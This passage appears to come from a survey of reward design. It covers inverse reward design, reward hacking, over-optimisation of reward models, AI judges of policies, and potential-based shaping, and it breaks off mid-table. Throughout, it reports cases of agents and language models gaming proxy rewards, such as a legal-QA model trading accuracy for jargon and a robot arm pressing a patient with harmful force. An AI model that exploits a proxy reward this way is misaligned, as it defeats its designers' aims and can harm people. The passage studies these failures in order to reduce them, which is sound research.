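Most designers have already written a reward function before being asked for demonstrations or comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposed treating that function as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about how the designer values anything absent from them.

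In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths to a target. Her reward favours short routes and dirt over grass. It has no penalty for lava because she never expected any, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava whenever that is the quickest way.

In the optimal reward problem, the agent is limited, and a skilled designer may deliberately give it a reward other than the true one. Inverse reward design instead assumes that the designer is limited and has written a proxy reward that differs from the true reward by mistake.

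### How a written reward becomes evidence

The method needs the proxy reward, a model of the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have written, the set of possible true rewards, and a model of how an agent behaves under a given reward. It returns a probability for every possible true reward.

The central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and grass cells. Let w be the true weights, p the proxy's weights, and f(p) the expected feature totals when an agent optimises p in the training environment. The agent's expected true return is then w·f(p), and the model of the designer is

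P(p | w) = exp(β · w·f(p)) / Z(w).

The constant β measures confidence in the designer, as α did for demonstrators in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·f(p′)) over every proxy p′ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns the model around:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·f(p)) / Z(w).

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and one with four steps, two of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer's proxy subtracts another 2 for each grass cell. The proxy return is −6 for the dirt route and −8 for the shorter one, so the agent takes the dirt route. The true penalty per grass cell is either 0 or 3, with equal prior probability. The dirt route has a true return of −6 in both cases, so the exponential alone cannot distinguish them.

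Z separates the two penalties because it includes the true return of the alternative route, the short cut. That return is −4 if the grass penalty is 0 and −10 if it is 3. With β = 1, and with half of the possible proxies leading to each route, a designer whose true penalty is 0 has a 12% chance of writing a proxy that leads to the dirt route, while a designer whose true penalty is 3 has a 98% chance. The posterior is therefore 11% for a penalty of 0 and 89% for a penalty of 3.

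The proxy's charge of 2 affects the inference only through the route it produces. Any charge above 1 produces the same route, so a proxy with a charge of 20 would provide the same evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the way people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

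### Two approximations, and a common misdescription

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every proxy the designer could have written, and finding f(p′) for each one means solving a planning problem. With six features and ten possible weights for each, there are a million proxies. Z also depends on w, so the sum must be recomputed for every candidate true reward, although the planned behaviour can be reused.

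The first approximation draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up only the terms for those proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate true reward in the sample. A small sample might otherwise contain no proxy that leads to good behaviour under that candidate, which would make Z much too small.

The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths through the training environment:

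Z(w) ≈ (sum over all paths of exp(reward of the path under w))^β.

This is the normalising constant of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The program plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the feature totals, and runs inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had supplied β demonstrations with those totals. In the grass example, this method gives the same posterior as the exact calculation if the two routes are the only paths and β = 1.

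The second approximation may explain an error in the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, which introduces inverse reward design as a way for agents to learn from expert demonstrations. The designer supplies a reward function, not demonstrations, and the "demonstrations" in the second approximation are the program's own plans. Later in the same section, the survey describes the method as treating the proxy as demonstrations, which is more accurate but applies only to the second approximation. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) correctly defines the task as inferring a true reward from a proxy.

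### Planning for the worst case

If the training maps contain no lava, every path through them has a lava total of 0. The lava weight then drops out of both the exponential and Z, so weights of 0 and −6 fit the proxy equally well, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose the robot encounters lava after training. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take a 4-step path that crosses one lava cell or an 8-step detour around it.

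| How the robot plans | Lava weight | 4-step path | 8-step detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | 0 | −4 | −8 | Lava |
| Uses the posterior average | −3 | −7 | −8 | Lava |
| Assumes the worst case | −6 | −10 | −8 | Detour |

Averaging over the posterior fails to avoid the lava because it produces a single reward and discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case return across the samples.

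The detour is worse on average, because it wastes four steps if lava is harmless and gains only 2 in reward if the penalty for lava is 6. Worst-case planning is still reasonable if the designer minds a disaster more than the reward values reflect, or doubts that the prior includes penalties large enough to represent one. If the second candidate weight were −20, the average would be −10, and the robot that averages over the candidates would take the detour too.

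An agent can take the worst case over a whole path or at each step separately. Suppose one sample gives lava −6 and ice 0, and another gives lava 0 and ice −6. A path that crosses one cell of each loses 6 under either sample. Taking the worst sample at each step gives a loss of 12, a total that neither sample gives on its own. The more pessimistic per-step version was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, probably because a small set of samples may include a bad value for each terrain without including one sample in which every terrain is bad.

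Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the feature encoding happens to give action B all zeros, B's reward is 0 under every sample, and the agent will choose it unless action A's reward is positive under all of them. Adding a constant to the features could reverse this choice without changing the task. One remedy is to set the starting state's reward to zero, which makes a very uncertain agent stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features seen in training, so that the agent falls back on familiar behaviour.

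### The Lavaland experiments

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared it with the share for a robot that planned with the proxy reward as written.

The two simpler versions gave the robot direct indicators of terrain. In the side-effect version, the lava indicator was never active in training, so the proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary. In the reward-hacking version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. If the proxy relied on the second sensor, a robot that followed the proxy literally was drawn to lava. Under inverse reward design,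 weights on either sensor were equally plausible, and worst-case planning sent the robot to a target that both sensors registered as a target. This approach reliably prevented the failures in both versions.

The harder versions removed the indicators. Instead, each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer, who had forgotten about lava, valued a target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. One version fitted a linear reward to the raw observations, using 1,000 examples. The other trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and gave each label the designer's value.

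Results with raw observations were much like those of the simpler versions, but with the classifier the agent entered lava more often under every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of three wrong labels, and on a map with several lava cells it was likely to label at least one of them a target. The inference also had to reproduce the classifier's effect with a linear reward, which it could not do accurately.

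These results show that the inference can produce useful uncertainty, but the literal robot is a weak baseline. A simple rule to avoid any terrain absent from the training maps would also pass the side-effect test. The reward-hacking version is better evidence because each sensor's reading looked familiar and only the combination was new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limitations of their method. Inference requires planning, which is a bottleneck for larger problems. The rewards are linear, so the method needs features that can express what matters. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well. The model of the designer allows for random errors but not systematic ones. No real designers took part in the experiments. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would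 drive around a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to choose those questions. They point out that a finished proxy shows only which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment. Alice, now designing a flight-booking assistant, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks that flight, and never notices that the reward leaves out overnight flights.

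Their method has her choose, from a small set of reward functions, the one that works best in the training environment. If she is given two that both ignore layovers, one may lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

After each answer, the program updates its posterior by inverse reward design. This takes much less computation than before, because Z now covers only the rewards in the question. The program chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, excluding uncertainty that comes from the designer's inconsistency. It builds each question one reward at a time, so choosing five options from a pool of 100 rewards takes about 500 evaluations. Evaluating every possible set of five would take about 75 million.

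In a second type of question, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest. These questions are easier to answer when the features have a clear meaning.

The experiments used a choice among 100 flights and navigation on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects. They measured regret in new environments, meaning the true return lost compared with the best possible policy. Small questions did worse than the original method at first, but overtook it after as few as five answers. Questions about linear rewards could even identify a quadratic true reward with hundreds of interaction terms. When the program's candidates for the true reward were wrongly limited to linear functions, its posterior narrowed but it still performed badly in new environments. A narrow posterior therefore does not guarantee safety if the candidates exclude the true reward.

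Mindermann and colleagues simulated all the answers with the same designer model that their inference assumed, which favours the method. Their questions also don't solve the lava problem, because comparing behaviour on maps without lava cannot reveal the designer's weight for lava.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore keeps querying the designer after deployment. The program collects the environments the agent encounters, queries the designer about them in batches, and carries the posterior over to the next batch. Until the program has queried the designer about a new feature, the agent maximises either the worst-case reward or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. In the lava example, the short path has an average reward of −7 and a variance of 9, so any multiple above 1/9 makes the agent take the detour. Liampas reports that the method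 adapts quickly to new features, but tested it only on grids.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for the missing cases before deployment. Their program proposes a new environment in which the designer's revised reward should be most informative. In a simplified driving task, the current reward often failed in these environments. One was a nearly empty road where two other cars were enough to cause a crash. Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution designed rewards for the task. Rewards designed with the program's proposals led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those designed with random or crowded scenes. But the program can only propose environments that the simulator can generate, so it could help a designer who never thought of lava only if someone else had added lava to the simulator.

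### One reward for each environment

Designers often fix a reward in one environment and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined them:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(p₁ | w, environment 1) · P(p₂ | w, environment 2) · …

A map with only dirt and grass provides evidence about the trade-off between those two terrains, and a map with only grass and gravel does the same for that pair. The robot plans with the posterior average because the aim here is to make design easier, not to guard against unknown terrain.

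This study tested real people, unlike most work on inverse reward design. Thirty crowd workers tuned rewards for five grid maps, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. They adjusted sliders until the planned path matched a path shown on the screen. Participants found it easier to design a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. Averaged over the two experiments, designing the rewards separately also took 51.4% less time, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

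Part of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. To test this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. Regret fell on the grid maps, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

Further studies on grids found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, because the trade-offs were easy with either method when there were only two, and a map with all five was as complicated as the whole task. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. All the participants had a target path to copy, so the results apply to designers who can already recognise the right behaviour in each environment.

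### When the proxy fails where it was written

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works reasonably well in the training environment. In the corridor, the reward of 0.5 per move right violates this assumption, because the agent paces back and forth and never arrives. The inference would treat pacing as good behaviour and favour true rewards under which pacing earns a high return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* states more generally that proxies in its test environments do not lead to the near-optimal behaviour that inverse reward design requires.

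Its own method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. People compare runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy, which may be an older policy or a simple rule. Training keeps the correction small where the written reward already favours the run people chose, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the rejected run. In the corridor, a person would prefer the direct walk to pacing, and a penalty of 0.5 for each move left would fix the reward without changing the return of the direct walk.

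On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good performance. A program using the Bradley–Terry model judged the comparisons in place of people, so the saving in human effort is still uncertain. The method corrects failures that people have seen, but because it doesn't keep a posterior over reward functions, it gives the agent no reason to be cautious about hazards that nobody has encountered, such as lava.

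A designer may also misunderstand the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches will reward pressing the wrong one. They prove that in such cases there may be no single reward that produces the desired outcome both in the supervisor's mistaken model and in reality. The example depends on rewarding the press, since a reward for arriving in the safe state would work in both. But designers often reward actions as well as outcomes, so the problem matters in practice.

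The program uses the supervisor's beliefs and written reward to work out which states the supervisor may want the robot to reach or avoid, and asks the supervisor when it cannot satisfy all of these possible wishes. On grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, it needed one to 15 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations on average, but it did not compute a posterior or plan for the worst case, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

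### Whether the inference has scaled

Other methods are also cautious but get their uncertainty from a different source. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) measure uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks and train a policy for the worst k of N sampled rewards. This ranges from worst-case planning at k = 1 to planning for the average at k = N. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces learning updates where the proxy reward is likely to be wrong. Both approaches suit larger learners, but neither uses the fact that a designer wrote the reward for particular environments.

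The extensions that kept the full inference were limited to grids, flight choices, simplified driving and robot-arm planning. Planning is still the main obstacle. He and Dragan's program has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every candidate environment, so 1,000 samples and 100 environments would mean 100,000 problems per proposal. Their driving simulator allowed them to solve their problems in parallel, but they describe combining the program directly with reinforcement learning as intractable, since each problem would need its own training run.

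Searches over reward programs already train dozens of policies under different rewards in one environment, and those policies could supply the sampled behaviour for Z with little extra computation. Several dozen is a small sample, though, and the designer would still need features that distinguish lava from dirt.

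## Is there a measure of success that can be trusted?

Optimisation, exploration and inference differ first in the measure of success they rely on. Optimisation relies on a task score and exploration on a task reward that is correct but may be sparse, while inference relies on neither.

The case for relying on a score is that checking a result is usually easier than describing how to achieve it. If the score is reliable, the reward itself does not have to look right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far the rewards found by four search methods were from the benchmarks' own rewards, ignoring differences that cannot change the best policy. On the Meta-World tasks, the rewards moved slightly further away over five rounds of search. A reward's closeness to the benchmark's own was almost unrelated to the score of the policy it trained.

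A sparse task reward leaves less to get wrong than a reward with many helper terms, which is the argument for using one. But a novelty bonus makes the agent search for anything that triggers the reward, including states the designer did not mean to reward.

Proponents of the inference view reply that the people who write scores also struggle to write rewards, and leave the same things out of both. For example, if the score for delivering a package depends only on where the package ends up, a robot can get full marks by throwing it there.

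### What people saw in high-scoring policies

The BIRD researchers checked their benchmarks' scores against human judgment. Two of them watched 257 clips of policies that the search methods had trained and rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected), each on a five-point scale. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

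The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 means both put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Suite | Clips | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
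| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two columns suggest that the two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the score. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often did not show whether the tool touched the right spot. The score is therefore probably the better measure there. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the score, which rewards staying upright and moving forward whether or not the robot walks or crawls as a person would.

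Nine of the HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The high scorers were not unusual in this, since 70 of the raters' 73 naturalness ratings for that suite were the lowest possible. The nine policies, like the scripted ones that hopped backwards or rocked in place, show that a policy can score highly without moving normally, but not that searching for a high score makes movement less natural.

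Naturalness is also partly a matter of taste. The two raters' naturalness ratings had a correlation of only 0.54, against 0.83 for completion, and a designer who only wants speed may be happy with a robot that hops. Assistax reports a more serious failure, in which a robot arm that had learned to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons. This is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The Assistax rewards already include terms for contact force, but these did not prevent the harmful force. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the same benchmark, meant to represent human preferences.

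The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. Only about 20 clips had ratings from both of them, and only two tasks came from HumanoidBench. Most of the successful policies were also acceptable. Of 75 clips in which the raters considered the task well completed, 11 were very unnatural.

### When a better agent does worse

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards had the right aims but the wrong weights, some replaced a measure with one that sounds equivalent, and some measured the right thing over too small an area. Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their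 networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and compared each agent's return under the flawed reward with its return under a "true" reward.

Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. In four of the five the drop was sudden, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, for example, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine travel at 30 and the average rises to 27, but the tenth car never arrives. Smaller networks learned to merge, and larger ones learned to stop the car. The planning agent in the corridor also did worse when it looked further ahead.

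Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures. In most cases the two had a clear positive correlation across 30 runs of the same policy, even when optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation was also higher early in training than at the end, so a designer who tested the proxy on early policies would have been too optimistic.

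Four of the proxies did no damage. One of them, in Riverraid, rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, which also earned them more points. Pan and colleagues wrote the true rewards themselves, and some of those are debatable. For example, the larger networks lowered the diabetic patient's medical risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, but many patients would call it a success.

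### How much optimisation a reward model can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same problem more exactly in reward models. They replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the large model could easily score any answer, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

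They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, using natural logarithms. In the formulas below, d is its square root. One method, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The true reward followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

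reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers per question. The true reward falls back to 0 at d = 4, although the proxy reward keeps rising.

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. For the true reward to fall, the errors must have a pattern that the policy can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which led the policy to keep apologising until training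 collapsed.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this kind of reward as a weighted sum of real quality and an irrelevant feature. Suppose the irrelevant feature is an apology, and the weights are 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for the apology. A good answer with quality 0.9 and no apology scores 0.63, while a mediocre one with quality 0.5 and an apology scores 0.65.

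Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had only the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues did not control for distance. Gao and colleagues also tried only two policy sizes.

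Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the reinforcement learning curve in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

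√(the smaller of K and ln M),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of up to four billion parameters. It implies that extra comparisons soon bring little. When data is the limit, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the gain by about 3%. But the theory assumes that the designer picks the pairs without any knowledge of their quality. It therefore does not cover designers who keep asking people about the newest policy's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did.

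In some cases the decline starts almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

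*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this pattern, in which the proxy rises while performance on an independent measure falls, as a working sign of over-optimisation. The sign does not appear if the policy exploited the proxy from the start or if the exploit leaves quality unchanged. Detecting it also requires an independent measure. The legal model's developers had one because the questions had known answers, but there may be none for a robot's gait or an essay.

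### A model that rates each subtask

Several recent systems choose rewards without using a task score. RDA, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), was designed to detect when robots reach the goal in the wrong way. A vision-language model, GPT-5 in the experiments, divides the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and writes reward programs with terms for these subtasks. After training, the model examines images from each policy's runs and the values of the reward terms. It rates every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a written reason. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating. The model then revises the subtasks and the reward code to address the failures it described.

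In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a box while keeping contact with it. The robot leaned its chest against the box instead of using both hands, so the hand-contact subtask received a score of 0.5. The revised reward multiplied the term for moving the box by the contact value of whichever hand touched it less, so pushing with the chest or one hand earned nothing from that term. The success rate on this task reached 100% early in the search, when the rating for following the instruction was still 0.30. That rating rose to 0.68 by the last round. A search guided by success rate alone would not have selected for this improvement, because the success rate had already reached its maximum.

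On four humanoid tasks, RDA's average rating for following instructions was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's own rewards. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. The two systems were closer on 12 tabletop tasks, where RDA had a rating of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90, and Eureka had 0.87 for both. In a test on one humanoid task and one tabletop task, most of the improvement in rating came from adding visual analysis of the behaviour, which raised it from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks then raised the rating only to 0.84, but it also improved the success rate.

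These ratings came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which watched five videos of each policy. Because one such model chose the rewards and a similar one graded the results, the ratings favour RDA, just as a comparison of success rates favours Eureka, which has access to the task score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about following instructions depends on GPT-4.1's judgment.

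RDA also relies partly on a success signal. It does not use the success rate to choose between rewards, but somebody still had to define success. Its prompts include the environment's code, which contains the exact condition for success, and an instruction to add a large reward when that condition holds.

The judge can also be inaccurate. In BIRD's study, human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for good and bad policies alike. Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but its average difference rose to about 0.42 on the best ones. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a vision-language judge becomes less useful as the search nears a good policy. Claude Opus 5 also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers found this by watching the clips, and then rendered them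 again from better angles.

### Comparing races, with a person watching

Most people understand the instruction "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship", but few could write it as a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Eureka, used an instruction like this to train agents for a realistic racing game. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter picked five of them, and the system trained an agent under each. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents using video and recorded driving data, and the Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round.

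To test the judge, ten people who knew the game compared some of the same pairs from video:

| Source of the choice | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and driving data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with driving data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model was almost as good as a second person, but mainly because it had the driving data. A judge that saw only the video would have been much weaker.

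Ma and colleagues still needed a score to evaluate the final agents. They used finishing position and disqualified any agent that spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. They added the off-track limit after seeing agents take illegal shortcuts. They took the thresholds from GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players and was trained with a reward that experts designed by hand.

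All ten searches with human comments produced an agent that passed, and three of those agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten agents passed. Both versions used the same kind of judge to choose the winners, so a judge that agrees with people on most pairs was not enough to make the search reliable. The higher pass rate came from the human comments on one agent per round. A researcher who knew the project well gave those comments, and an ordinary user's might help less.

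The filter that picked five rewards out of ten probably contributed little. It preferred rewards that agreed with the judge's earlier choices, but it needed about 100 choices to be clearly better than guessing, and a whole search collected at most 40.

### A success detector for real robots

A physical robot has no simulator to report whether a pin is in its hole. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write the success check. For each task, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and how fast the check had to be. For a zip-tie task, the agent wrote a program that finds the strap and the head in the camera images and tests whether the strap passes through the head. The agent tuned the program against labelled images that it could not train on, and it could not change how the program's accuracy was calculated. The finished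 check took less than 150 milliseconds.

The zip-tie check requires two camera views to agree, which can prevent most false rewards. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and a detector recognises every success but also accepts 2% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, it rewards 100 successes and 198 failures, so about two thirds of the rewards are false. If a second camera has the same error rate, its errors are independent of the first's, and both cameras have to agree, false rewards drop to about four. In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, since a hand can block both views. For pin insertion, the agent combined the image with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper, signals that are less likely to fail together.

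Once the detector is finished, it no longer changes, and other agents use it to improve the robot's policy without human help. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties, with eight attempts allowed per run.

The held-out images make it harder for the agent to write a detector that only memorises its examples. But the agent may study its failures on those images, and each round of adjustment makes them a less independent test. The images also show situations that people chose to record, not those that a policy reaches after hours of training against the detector. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem in Pong when all the comparisons came from early in training. Checking for it would take little effort: people could label a fresh sample of the trained robot's attempts that the detector marks as successes.

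### Which remedies have been tried

A better score can fix a failure once somebody has seen it, as with the illegal shortcuts, but it is harder to know in advance which score will remain reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that generate reasoning before giving a judgement. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when policies were trained against them.

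Another option is to optimise less. Searches over reward programs already do this to some extent. Picking the best of 40 independent candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.7, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n. This limits the damage from random errors in the score, but it does not help with something the score leaves out. For example, if the score ignores gait and all 40 policies hop, the selected policy will hop too.

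Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. In BIRD's tests, asking the same vision-language model several times brought no clear benefit. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models reduced the harm from over-optimisation, though models trained on the same comparisons may share the same errors. Judges with different information look more promising, since video and driving data together did better than either alone in the racing study.

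Human checks have the strongest support, mainly from the racing study, although that study covers one game with ten searches per version. People also can't judge from a video how hard a robot is pressing. Checking every policy takes time, and the shortcuts tried so far are unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that flag a policy if its actions differ too much from those of a trusted one. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tests. Checking only the cases where raters feel unsure may not work either. In BIRD's study, low-confidence ratings were slightly closer to the benchmark score than medium-confidence ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

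The remaining remedy is to let uncertainty about the reward affect what the agent does, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. This requires an estimate of where the proxy reward is wrong, which cannot be obtained from the proxy alone. Inverse reward design gets this estimate from the environment the designer had in mind, but its tests have mostly used small problems such as grid maps. The same approach might suit the scratching arm, because its reward already included a term for contact force and the designer could treat that term's weight as uncertain. Worst-case planning would then favour a lighter touch, if the candidate weights included a large enough penalty for force.

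## May a designed reward change which behaviour is best?

The three views also differ on whether a designed reward may change which policy is best. Inference methods try to recover the true reward, so a reward with a different best policy is a mistake. Designers who add a novelty bonus want the task reward to determine the final policy, but accept that the bonus may change the best policy while it lasts. Optimisation methods evaluate a reward only by the agent it trains. In Sorg's experiment, a penalty on fish helps a short-lived agent collect more value for the designer, so it doesn't matter that a perfect agent with the same reward would avoid fish.

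A designer who trusts the task reward and only wants faster learning can add rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

### Potential-based shaping and its proof

The method comes from Ng and colleagues. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a score, such as a guess at how close it is to the goal. For each move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

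F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that, for any potential, the policies that are best with this addition are exactly the policies that are best without it.

To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Every later state's potential cancels in the same way. After T moves, only the two ends of the run are left:

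γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run ends in a terminal state with potential 0, the first term is 0. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

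In the five-cell corridor, let the potential be the cell number, except that cell 4, where the episode ends, has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct walk gives:

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Discount | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
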